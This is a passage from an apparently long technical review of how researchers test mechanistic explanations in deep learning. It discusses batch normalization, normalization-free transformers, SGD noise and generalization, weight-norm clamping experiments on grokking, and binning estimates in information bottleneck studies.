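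Santurkar and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to the definition. For each layer, they computed the gradient G of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. They then updated all the earlier layers but not this one, and computed its gradient again on the same batch, giving G′. The size of the difference, ‖G − G′‖, measures how much the layer would have to adjust because the earlier ones changed. In the VGG networks, batch normalization left this shift about the same or made it larger. In a 25-layer linear network trained with full-batch gradient descent, there was almost no shift without normalization, and G and G′ were nearly uncorrelated with it, yet the normalized network trained far better.

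This experiment tests the explanation only if changes in gradients capture what Ioffe and Szegedy meant by changes in distributions. Its result also depends on how far the earlier layers move in one step, so a network may show more shift partly because it learns quickly. In a third experiment, which avoids both problems, Santurkar and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in the normalization with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. The input distributions in these networks shifted more than in the unnormalized network, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalization. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that a smaller shift explains the benefit of batch normalization in the networks tested.

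### Smoothness, learning rates and residual blocks

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. On a smoother surface, the loss and its gradient change less over a given step, so gradient descent can take larger steps safely. Part of their argument is mathematical. Consider one layer, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs across a batch of m examples. If ĝ is the corresponding gradient after adding batch normalization, then

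‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²)(‖g‖² − ⟨1, g⟩²/m − ⟨x̂, g⟩²/m),

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product and 1 is a list of m ones. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would move all the outputs up or down together, and the second is the part that would stretch them. Normalization cancels both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss. The factor γ²/σ² makes the gradient smaller still when σ is larger than γ, but makes it larger when σ is smaller than γ.

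The smoothness account predicts that normalized networks will have more stable gradients, and that other methods of smoothing the loss surface will also help training. Both predictions held. Early in training, the gradients of the VGG network with batch normalization were almost a hundred times more stable along the direction of the step, and the alternative normalizations improved both smoothness and training. But in all these experiments, smoothness changed only because the normalization did. Showing that smoothness causes the faster training would require varying smoothness while leaving the normalization alone. The case against internal covariate shift is stronger than the case for smoothness. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes another claim by Santurkar and colleagues, that normalization gives training a better starting point.

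Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) argued in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that most of the benefit of batch normalization comes from allowing higher learning rates. They proposed that it stops a large update from making activations grow out of control as they pass through a deep network. If so, the benefit should disappear when networks with and without normalization train at the same low rate. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network. Without normalization, the network trained only at a rate of 0.0001 and needed about 2,400 passes through the data. With normalization, it could train at 0.1 in 165 passes. At 0.0001, the normalized network did no better than the unnormalized one.

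In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) explained the benefit of batch normalization by how residual blocks behave at the start of training. A block turns its input x into x + f(x), where f(x) is the correction. Without normalization, the correction initially has about the same variance as the input, so the signal's variance doubles at every block and reaches 2^ℓ after ℓ blocks. With normalization, the correction has a variance of about 1, so the signal's variance grows by only about 1 per block, and the correction in block ℓ supplies about 1/(ℓ + 1) of the total. Deep blocks therefore initially pass their input on almost unchanged, which keeps gradients well behaved.

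If normalization helps by making the corrections small at the start of training, then making them small without normalization should also work. De and Smith tested this by multiplying each correction by a learned number that started at zero, a method they called SkipInit. A 1,000-layer network trained this way reached 94.3 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6 percent for batch normalization. When the number started at 1, networks of 100 and 1,000 layers failed to train. Another variant kept the signal from growing but left the corrections as large as the inputs. It reached 88.9 percent with 100 layers and failed with 1,000. So for very deep networks, it was not enough to prevent runaway activations at the start, the problem that Bjorck and colleagues emphasized. Versions of batch normalization that didn't shrink the corrections relative to the input also failed at large depths.

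De and Smith then tested the learning-rate account on a 16-layer network. With small batches, the best learning rates with and without normalization were similar, and both were well below the highest rate at which training remained stable. The normalized network was still more accurate, which contradicts the general claim that higher rates are the main benefit of normalization. It doesn't contradict Bjorck and colleagues' own result, because their unnormalized network had 110 layers and could train only at extremely low rates, so the maximum rate was a serious limitation. De and Smith agreed that higher rates help with large batches, and listed three benefits of normalization in order of importance: it makes very deep residual networks trainable, permits higher learning rates, and reduces overfitting.

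The residual-block account also has a limited scope. It cannot explain the improvement that Santurkar and colleagues found in VGG networks, which have no residual blocks. They avoided residual networks because the structure of those networks already provides some of the benefits of batch normalization. "Batch normalization helps training" probably describes several phenomena with partly different causes, which would explain how each group could find good evidence for its own account.

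Textbooks disagree about the original explanation. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that it seems invalid, but adds that thousands of similarly vague claims appear in machine learning papers every year. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents normalization as the solution to internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats the shift and smoothness accounts as complementary, and considers smoothness easier to test directly. Both accounts could be right in principle, but Santurkar and colleagues' results suggest that reducing shift explains little of normalization's benefit in the networks they studied.

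### Networks that do without normalization

With SkipInit, residual networks can train without normalization, at least with batches of ordinary size. On ImageNet, at a batch size of 256, a 50-layer network reached 74.9 percent accuracy with SkipInit and 75.0 percent with batch normalization. At a batch size of 4,096, it reached only 70.8 percent with SkipInit, compared with 74.9 percent with batch normalization. SkipInit replaced one benefit of normalization but not the ability to use the high learning rates that large batches need.

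Transformers usually have layer normalization, which computes a mean and variance for each token (roughly, each word or image patch) instead of across a batch. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced it with

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a learned scale. The tanh function is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1, so it squashes extreme values. The replacement computes no means or variances, yet an image transformer using it reached 82.5 percent on ImageNet, compared with 82.3 percent for layer normalization. In language models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, the final training loss was within 0.01 of the original. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) then found that a similar S-shaped function called erf outperformed both layer normalization and the tanh version on a range of tasks.

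These results refute the claim that transformers need normalization layers to train well. Zhu and colleagues proposed that layer normalization works by squashing extreme values, after noticing that plots of a normalization layer's outputs against its inputs often look like a tanh curve. *SCALAR* (2025) suggests that squashing may be the main benefit. Training collapsed when Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept only the learned scale, which further supports their proposal.

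But that experiment shows only that their replacement needs the squashing. A car converted to an electric motor stops when its battery is removed, but that doesn't mean its old gasoline engine ran on a battery. Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with one that limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input, which reached 82.5 percent on the same image task, again slightly above layer normalization. By the same reasoning, layer normalization would have to work mainly by restraining the weights. *NoMorelization* (2022) replaces part of what batch normalization does with injected noise, and concludes that earlier replacements had missed batch normalization's regularizing noise. Each successful replacement suggests a different mechanism, and they can't all be the main one.

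The tanh layer may not remove normalization completely. Zhu and colleagues found that the learned scale α closely followed 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, both during training and across layers afterwards. A normalization layer also divides by the standard deviation, although α applies the same scale to every token. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives another function that imitates layer normalization more closely than tanh does at extreme values. In preliminary experiments, the tanh layer worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in classic residual networks, so the claim that normalization is unnecessary needs a separate test there.

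### Is sampling noise why networks generalize?

Bjorck and colleagues also found that higher learning rates made networks more accurate on test images, as well as faster to train. They attributed the gain in accuracy to noise in SGD. Each SGD step equals the full-batch step plus a random error whose expected squared size is at most η²C/|B|, where η is the learning rate, |B| is the batch size, and C measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary. Higher learning rates and smaller batches therefore allow more noise. Many researchers thought this noise improves generalization by steering training toward flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

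In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tried to match SGD's accuracy without sampling noise. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, computing each full-batch update from all 50,000 training images. The table shows how accuracy on held-out images improved as they changed the method.

| Method | Passes through the data | Updates | Accuracy |
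|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The gap of 20 percentage points between the first two rows can't be attributed to noise alone. Full-batch training makes only one update per pass through the data, so removing the noise also cut the number of updates from 117,000 to 300, which breaks Woodward's fourth condition. Training for longer and clipping gradients, which shortens any gradient above a set length and so prevents very large steps, together recovered about 18 of the 20 points. The training loss was by then similar to SGD's, so most of the original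 gap came from poor optimization.

To close the rest, Geiping and colleagues used an earlier theoretical result about SGD. With steps of realistic size, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimizing the loss plus a penalty,

L(θ) + (η/4) × the average of ‖g_B‖² over the batches,

where g_B is the gradient for batch B. Full-batch gradient descent has a similar hidden penalty, (η/4)‖∇L‖², based on the gradient for the whole dataset. The average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of their average plus their variance. SGD's penalty is therefore larger by η/4 times the variance between batches, which is zero only when all the batches agree. This extra penalty is a systematic effect of the sampling noise, and researchers can add it to the loss without sampling anything.

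Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty over fixed blocks of images. With blocks of 128, it raised accuracy from 93.85 to 94.70 percent. Adding the penalty and doubling the learning rate raised accuracy to 95.54 percent, but doubling the rate without the penalty reduced it to 93.75. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made little difference (95.81 percent, against 95.70 without it). This makes it unlikely that the penalty simply improves any training method, and fits the idea that SGD already produces the same effect.

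Some randomness remained because the images were randomly cropped and flipped during training. Geiping and colleagues therefore made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on that fixed set. Full-batch training reached 95.11 percent accuracy and SGD reached 95.20. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17 percent, compared with 84.32 for SGD with its usual settings and 90.07 for SGD after retuning. Full-batch training matched or exceeded SGD in three of four other networks and was half a percentage point behind in the fourth.

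These experiments refute the claim that good generalization requires sampling noise. Geiping and colleagues point out that researchers had spent years tuning networks and training settings for small batches. Earlier attempts to match SGD with full batches failed, even after extensive tuning, because researchers had not found the right settings. Some had taken these failures as a sign of a fundamental limit.

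Geiping and colleagues replaced the noise in SGD with a penalty designed to imitate its effect, but noise could still be what improves generalization in ordinary SGD. We would expect their penalty to succeed if noise normally helps by producing that same penalty. They call noise an "intermediate factor" and claim only that other methods can provide the same benefits. To test whether noise helps this way in ordinary training, one could keep the random batches but cancel the penalty they produce, by subtracting η/4 times the variance between batch gradients from the loss. Accuracy should fall if noise helps through this penalty. If accuracy doesn't fall, noise either works in another way or contributes little.

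Adding noise to full-batch training is a less useful test. Geiping and colleagues tried two simple kinds of random noise with the original full-batch settings, and got 61.41 and 79.25 percent. Neither came close to SGD, but both runs had only 300 updates, and neither kind of noise had the structure that sampling produces. Randomness also seemed to help slightly when they reshuffled the images before each pass, which improved SGD from 95.25 to 95.70 percent. The difference almost disappeared when they replaced batch normalization with a method that doesn't depend on the batch, so reshuffling had mostly been helping the normalization layers.

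Other researchers have removed gradient descent. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues drew random weights repeatedly until a network fit a small set of training images. On simple two-class problems, these networks generalized about as well as networks trained with SGD, which suggests that a network's structure can be enough for good generalization in such cases. But when Peleg and Hein compared random and SGD-trained networks in 2024, also with few training examples, they found that making networks wider improved generalization because of SGD, not the architecture. Making networks deeper hurt generalization similarly in both kinds. So even on small problems, whether SGD contributes to generalization depends on which networks researchers compare.

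## Holding the supposed cause at fixed levels

Removing a process tests it at only one level, zero, and may introduce a substitute cause. Researchers can instead clamp the supposed cause, holding it at a chosen value throughout training, and repeat the run at several values. If the phenomenon becomes stronger or slower as the clamped value rises, and nothing else differs between the runs, the quantity affects it. An experiment of this kind has clarified a long dispute over whether the weight norm causes grokking.

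### The standard task

Most of the evidence comes from modular addition. Addition modulo p has p² possible input pairs, or 12,769 when p is 113. Researchers typically train a network on about a third of the pairs and test it on the rest. Memorized answers don't help with pairs the network hasn't seen, so high test accuracy means it has found a general method.

An explanation of grokking has to account for why test accuracy rises long after training accuracy does, and for what eventually makes it rise.

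### What weight decay does in two accounts

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark looked for the answer in the weight norm. In *Omnigrok* (2022), they trained networks at many fixed norms and plotted the resulting losses. The training loss formed an L, high at small norms and near zero above a certain value. The test loss formed a U, with its lowest point in a band they called the Goldilocks zone. A network above that zone can fit its training examples perfectly and still generalize badly, and once it has fitted them, the training loss gives it almost no gradient to follow. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights. If γ is the strength of weight decay and nothing else moves the norm w, then

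w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−γt),

and the norm reaches the zone, at w_c, after a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Halving the weight decay should double the delay, and a network without any should never generalize.

Both predictions held in a small network that started with doubled weights. Without weight decay, it failed to generalize in 100,000 steps. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. But Liu and colleagues also found that a network predicting a property of molecules generalized late without weight decay when its initial weights were three times the usual size. They attributed this to some other, implicit form of regularization.

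The circuit-efficiency account of Varma and colleagues depends on how much norm a network needs to give confident answers by memorizing, and how much it needs when it uses the general rule. A circuit, or internal mechanism, is more efficient if it needs less norm. A memorizing circuit has to store every training example, so it should need more norm as the dataset grows, while the general rule should not. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much data that they relied on the general rule. The norm needed for a given level of confidence rose with dataset size only in the memorizing networks.

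The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Near that size, Varma and colleagues expected that a network might settle on a mixture of both, and in at least 6 of 200 runs, test accuracy did improve late but only to a middling level, which they called semi-grokking.

The two accounts differ on what weight decay does. In Liu and colleagues' account, it shrinks the norm of the whole network, and its strength determines how quickly this happens. Varma and colleagues argue that it penalizes norm, so training gradually shifts norm from the inefficient circuit to the efficient one. In their account, any amount of weight decay favors the same circuit, although more of it may speed up the shift.

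### Grokking while the norm rises

The network that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay is a counterexample to both accounts if they are meant to cover all grokking. It learned addition modulo 23, and its norm rose as it grokked, so it neither moved down into a Goldilocks zone nor ended with a solution smaller than the one it started from. Kumar and colleagues trained on an unusually large share of the data, 90 percent of the 529 pairs, which left only about 53 for testing. But they saw the same curves with most other moduli and in a regression task they could analyze mathematically.

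They explained the delay by how little a network's internal features change early in training. If the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, the network's output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

In lazy training, the gradient on the right never changes, so the network can only recombine the features it had at the start. If those features are poorly suited to the task, the network can fit its training examples but not generalize. Later, the weights move far enough that the approximation fails, the features change, and test loss falls. For this delay to occur, the dataset must be large enough for the network to eventually learn useful features, but not so large that it needs them to fit the training data.

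Kumar and colleagues used one number, α, to control how lazy the network is. They multiplied the network's output by α and divided the learning rate by α², which kept the speed of early training the same. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features barely move. Lowering α to 0.15 removed the delay in a one-layer transformer.

Large initial weights also make a network lazy, which suggests another explanation for the *Omnigrok* results. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights and using only 1,000 training images. Kumar and colleagues eliminated the grokking by lowering α, without changing the initial weight norm. In the transformer, they eliminated grokking by raising weight decay from 1 to 5, then brought it back by raising α from 0.5 to 1.4. This fits their suggestion that weight decay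 pushes networks out of lazy training.

These experiments are good evidence that output scale affects the delay, but weaker evidence that training switches from lazy to feature learning. Their transformer departed from the lazy approximation early and grokked anyway, so they described the transition as "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism" for delayed feature learning. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked a network's final layer separately from the layers beneath it, on modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks. The lower layers improved slowly from the beginning, while the final layer fitted the training examples much faster. This suggests that feature learning continues slowly during the plateau, and that α may simply set its speed.

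### Two later counterexamples

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (2024), Golechha repeated the MNIST experiment but subtracted a small multiple of the squared weight norm from the loss to make the norm rise. The network still grokked while its norm kept increasing. This refutes the claim that the norm must fall for a network to grok. Because Golechha's settings include a weight decay of 0.01, the result does not show that grokking can happen without weight decay, although later work has cited it for that.

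MNIST may also be a poor place to test explanations of grokking. Chou and colleagues traced the delay in the original MNIST experiment to its unusual training setup, which made the network's internal representation worse early in training, and they regard the result as a spurious case of grokking. If they are right, Golechha's counterexample is much weaker evidence against accounts of modular addition, and the MNIST evidence for the weight-norm account is also much weaker.

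In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on less data than they normally need to grok. They trained a teacher network until it grokked addition modulo 113, then trained a student on addition modulo 107, partly to match the teacher's output probabilities. The student generalized from 20 percent of the pairs without weight decay, while its norm rose. Without the teacher, networks given that much data did not generalize in 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

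Singh and colleagues concluded that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is the primary explanation of grokking. But in some of their runs the network learned from a teacher that had already learned modular addition. The teacher's outputs can pass on some of what it learned, so it is an obvious substitute cause. Their runs without a teacher fit the weight-decay accounts quite well. When trained on 30 percent of the pairs, networks with weight decay grokked, while networks without it had not grokked after 15,000 steps.

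These counterexamples all concern what grokking requires, and none measures how much the norm contributes in a network where it might be causing grokking.

### Clamping the norm

In 2022, Liu and colleagues had already held a transformer at 0.8 times its initial norm, and its training and test accuracy rose together with almost no delay. Because they tested only one level, the result can't show whether the norm has to cross a threshold or its size has a gradual effect.

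Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) used a range of levels in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Their main network had an embedding layer, which turns each number into a list of adjustable values, followed by two more layers of weights, with no normalization. They trained it on addition modulo 59 with 40 percent of the pairs, using full-batch AdamW and a weight decay of 1. They counted it as having grokked when test accuracy first reached 90 percent.

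They began with free runs, in which they only recorded the norm. It rose during memorization, peaked near step 340, and then fell. The networks grokked when it reached about 55. This critical norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 when they varied the share of pairs used for training from 30 to 65 percent. In runs with a weight decay of 3, it stayed near 49 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. This looks like a threshold, and observation alone could not have shown that it wasn't one.

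Holding the weight norm at fixed levels tests whether it causes grokking. After a network had memorized its training examples but before it grokked, Truong and colleagues began rescaling all its weights by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of the critical norm. Runs at different levels had the same initial weights, training pairs and early training. The table gives the median number of steps to grok over 16 runs, at the lowest and highest learning rates.

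| Held norm as a multiple of the critical norm (ρ) | Norm | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every level, so the critical norm is not a gate. It is just where the norm happens to be when a free run groks. But the norm had a large effect on timing. The delay T grew roughly exponentially,

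T ∝ e^(kρ),

with k about 7.5. Raising the held norm by 10 percent of the critical norm therefore roughly doubles the delay. A finer sweep of ten levels gave a k of 7.64, and the exponential fitted well up to a ρ of 1.25.

Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with other moduli. For 41, 53, 59 and 71, the separate estimates of k were 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07, and a shared value of 7.49 fitted all four almost as well. The estimates fall steadily as the modulus grows. The differences are within the noise, but four moduli are too few to rule out a slow drift. With a modulus of 31, networks held at 0.85 memorized the training pairs but did not grok in the time allowed, so a norm can also be too small for the task.

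In the paper's summary, the norm has about a 19-fold effect on the delay and the learning rate about a twofold effect. The 19-fold figure covers norms from 0.85 to 1.30 times the critical norm, a range over which an unbroken exponential would have given about 29-fold. From 0.85 to 1.15, the exponential implies a ratio of e^(7.5 × 0.30), or about 9.5. The measured ratio is 9.0 at the lowest learning rate and between 13 and 15 at the three higher rates. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the held norm, so the learning rate matters somewhat more than the summary suggests.

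At a ρ of 1.00, the clamp adjusts the weights after every step, as it does at other levels, yet these networks grokked at about the same time as free ones. The adjustments themselves therefore don't cause the delay. Truong and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the long delays at high norms can't be an effect of regularization, because no weight-decay setting brings a free run to such norms. The free runs in this comparison all had a weight decay of 1 or more. But elsewhere in the paper, free runs with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the 1.15 clamp.

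The length of the runs mattered too. At the lowest learning rate, no network held at 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps, and the group had earlier reported that a high norm prevents grokking. When they allowed 160,000 steps, every run at that level grokked. The other networks described above that failed to grok, including those Singh and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps, might also have grokked with more training.

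### Why a single rescaling did almost nothing

Truong and colleagues also tried rescaling the weights once and then letting training continue freely. Setting the norm between 0.70 and 1.30 times the critical value changed the time to grok by a factor of only 1.2. Sustained clamps over the narrower range of 0.90 to 1.15 changed it by a factor of 7.3.

The difference comes from how quickly training restores the norm. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, AdamW shrinks the weights by 0.1 percent per step. If nothing opposed it, weight decay would remove a 30 percent excess in about 260 steps. A free run takes roughly 4,000 steps to grok, so the network spends nearly the whole delay at its usual norm. In Woodward's terms, a single rescaling soon stops being an intervention on the norm because it no longer determines the norm's value.

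A null result from such an experiment is easy to misread. According to Truong and colleagues, Rupa (2026) rescaled feature size in image classifiers to 0.3 or 3 times its natural value and then stopped controlling it. The size returned to normal, the timing of a later stage of training barely changed, and Rupa concluded that feature size was not a cause. That conclusion assumes that the change lasted long enough to have an effect.

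Some one-time changes to the norm last through much of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, reports that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the initial norm. Truong and colleagues, however, found that starting from a low norm made no difference in their network. The strength of weight decay could explain the difference between these results. In Golechha's version of the MNIST experiment, weight decay alone would take about 69,000 of the 100,000 training steps to halve the norm, so enlarging the initial weights is almost the same as holding the norm high throughout training. In Truong and colleagues' network, the same halving would take about 700 steps.

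### Normalization, attention and parity

The effect of the norm depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention network with layer normalization, the total weight norm at which runs without clamping grokked varied widely. The norm of the final layer, which comes after the last normalization, was much more consistent. Clamping the norm of any one group of weights, including the final layer, delayed grokking by at most a factor of two.

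This makes sense because layer normalization cancels changes in the overall scale of the weights feeding into it. If those weights all double, the network still computes the same function. When Truong and colleagues removed layer normalization, the exponential relationship between ρ and delay returned and was twice as steep, with a k of about 15. The median delay rose from 718 steps at a ρ of 0.85 to 73,966 at 1.15, a factor of 103.

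They also tried sparse parity, in which the network must learn which few bits of a long string determine the answer. Runs without the clamp again grokked at a norm that barely changed with the learning rate, but this time the norm shifted with the amount of training data. Clamping the norm high had the same effect as using less weight decay, so on this task the clamp provides no separate evidence that the norm is the cause.

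### What survives

Networks don't need to reach a particular norm or have a falling norm to grok, since they grokked at all four levels while the clamp held the norm constant. Weight decay had almost no effect in these runs, because it shrinks all the weight matrices in proportion and the clamp immediately undid the shrinkage. A low norm is not sufficient for grokking, as the failures with a modulus of 31 show.

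The dose reading fits the evidence best, because in networks without normalization the norm strongly affects how long grokking takes, at least on modular addition and over the range tested. A version of the local reading also fits. When the norm is not held fixed, it falls after an early peak, and a network held at a higher norm groks much later, so the fall makes these networks grok sooner. Both claims are compatible with Kumar and colleagues' network, whose norm rose, and with results on other kinds of regularization. Truong and colleagues cite Notsawo and colleagues (2025), who produced grokking by pushing networks toward sparse or low-rank weights, often while the norm grew.

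One objection is that the norm matters only through the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Truong and colleagues attribute this view to Lyle and colleagues (2025). A higher norm makes each update relatively smaller, so the clamp changes both quantities. But the results in the table are evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 of the critical value cuts the relative size of an update by about a third, if AdamW's updates scale with the learning rate. An eightfold higher learning rate should more than make up for that. Yet networks held at 1.30 with the higher rate took 16,893 steps, while those held at 0.85 with the lower rate took 1,492. Recording the actual size of the updates would strengthen this argument.

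Output scale is harder to rule out. The main network passes its signal through three sets of weights in succession, so increasing them all by 30 percent roughly doubles the output. Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay by multiplying the output directly, and their account predicts that a network held at a high norm will be lazier and grok later. The circuit-efficiency account is also consistent with the clamp result. With a fixed total norm, a network can become more confident only by shifting norm to the efficient circuit, and training pushes it less strongly to do so if its large weights already make it confident. We therefore know from the clamp that the norm affects timing, but not how. A researcher could separate the two accounts by holding the norm high while dividing the output by a matching factor. If the delay disappeared, the norm would be acting through output scale, as the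 results with layer normalization already suggest.

### A theory that joins the accounts

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, finds no unified explanation of grokking in the literature and suggests that the existing accounts may describe one process at different levels. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, support this idea with a theorem showing that training with very small steps and a small weight decay λ has two phases. In the first, fast phase, weight decay is negligible and the network settles on a solution that fits the training data, typically the lazy solution if it started with large weights. After a time of about 1/λ, weight decay slowly moves the network through solutions that fit equally well, toward those with a smaller norm.

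The lazy account thus describes where the first phase ends, and the weight-norm account describes the second phase. Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers built from three underlying patterns, showing it about half the entries. The model soon fitted those entries using many more than three patterns. Much later, weight decay had shrunk all but three of them to almost nothing, and the model recovered the missing entries.

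The theorem concerns only the path of the weights, so it does not guarantee that solutions with a smaller norm generalize better. It also excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit unless something restrains them. Boursier and colleagues say that, as far as they know, grokking in regression requires weight decay. This claim conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' regression example, but the two groups may mean different things by fitting the data. Kumar and colleagues' network fitted its training examples imperfectly at first, and the remaining error could keep changing its features. In the theorem, the gradient is zero by the end of the first phase.

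That difference suggests another use for the clamp. In a regression task that satisfies the theorem, only weight decay still changes a network once it has fitted its training data exactly. Clamping the network's norm at that point should stop it from ever generalizing, whereas clamping only delayed generalization in Truong and colleagues' classifiers.

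## Changing the network and changing the measurement

Truong and colleagues could calculate the weight norm exactly at every step. But many mechanistic claims concern quantities that researchers have to estimate, and an estimate that works for one network may be misleading for another. If a result disappears in a new network, either that network trains differently or the estimate no longer tracks the quantity. This problem prolonged a dispute about the information bottleneck theory, which holds that deep networks generalize well because they discard irrelevant information about their inputs.

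### Mutual information and the information plane

Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy. If a variable T takes each value t with probability p(t), its entropy in bits is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

which equals log₂ N when T has N equally likely values. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X),

where H(T|X) is the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose X is the roll of a fair die and T records only whether the roll is even. Anyone who knows X also knows T, so H(T|X) is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. The roll itself has an entropy of about 2.58 bits, so T leaves out the other 1.58.

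In a neural network, X is the input, Y is the correct label, and T is the list of values that the units in one layer produce. The information plane is a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves during training. The point moves up when the layer gains information about the label, which researchers call fitting, and left when it loses information about the input, which they call compression.

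Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a good representation keeps what is relevant to the label and drops the rest. Formally, it minimizes I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight given to information about the label. If training pushed networks toward such representations, that could explain why they don't overfit, since a layer that has lost the irrelevant details of its inputs cannot rely on them.

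### Two phases in a small tanh network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks on inputs of 12 binary digits, with 4,096 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and the hidden units used the tanh function, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into.

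Over 50 runs with different initial weights, the layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred passes through the data, then slowly lost information about the input for thousands more. At about 350 passes, the average gradient went from large to small compared with its variation between batches. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that in this later period sampling noise makes the weights wander at random among settings with low training error, which reduces I(X;T).

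Their account combines three claims:

- **Phases:** deep networks first fit and then compress.
- **Generalization:** compression is why they generalize well.
- **Noise:** the random sampling in SGD causes the compression.

They wrote that the pattern of phases "seems to be a general property" of SGD training but needed checking on larger problems. But elsewhere in the paper, they said they were convinced that their observations were general.

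### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested all three claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, and concluded that none holds in general. They first reproduced the original result using the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

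ReLU has no upper limit, so bins from −1 to 1 could not cover its outputs. For each network, Saxe and colleagues instead found the largest value that any unit reached during training and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. In every ReLU layer, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU when they used another estimator on larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

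This experiment bears on the claim about phases because ReLU is a very common activation function, and a theory of deep learning that fails for ReLU networks has a much narrower scope. But changing the activation function also meant changing the bins, so we can't tell from this experiment alone whether the ReLU layers kept their information or the new bins failed to detect its loss.

### How bins create and hide compression

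Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a model of a single hidden unit. A smaller version, which is easy to work out by hand, has eight equally likely inputs (−4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4). The unit multiplies its input by a weight w and then applies tanh or ReLU. The weight grows during training, as weights did in all these networks. The table shows how many bits of information a researcher would measure with ten bins placed in different ways.

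| Weight | Tanh, equal bins from −1 to 1 | Tanh, bins equally spaced before tanh | ReLU, equal bins from 0 to 16 | ReLU, bins rescaled at each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a weight of 0.05, all the tanh outputs are close to zero and occupy only the two middle bins. At 0.3, they are spread out enough that each input has its own bin, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At 4, the outputs are very close to −1 or 1 and occupy only the two end bins. The measured information rises and then falls, as in the original experiment. But tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the exact outputs carry 3 bits at every weight.

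The next column uses the same tanh unit, but with bins equally spaced over values of wx from −16 to 16. This makes the output bins much narrower near −1 and 1, and the measured information never falls. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins this way in a full tanh network, compression disappeared from most layers.

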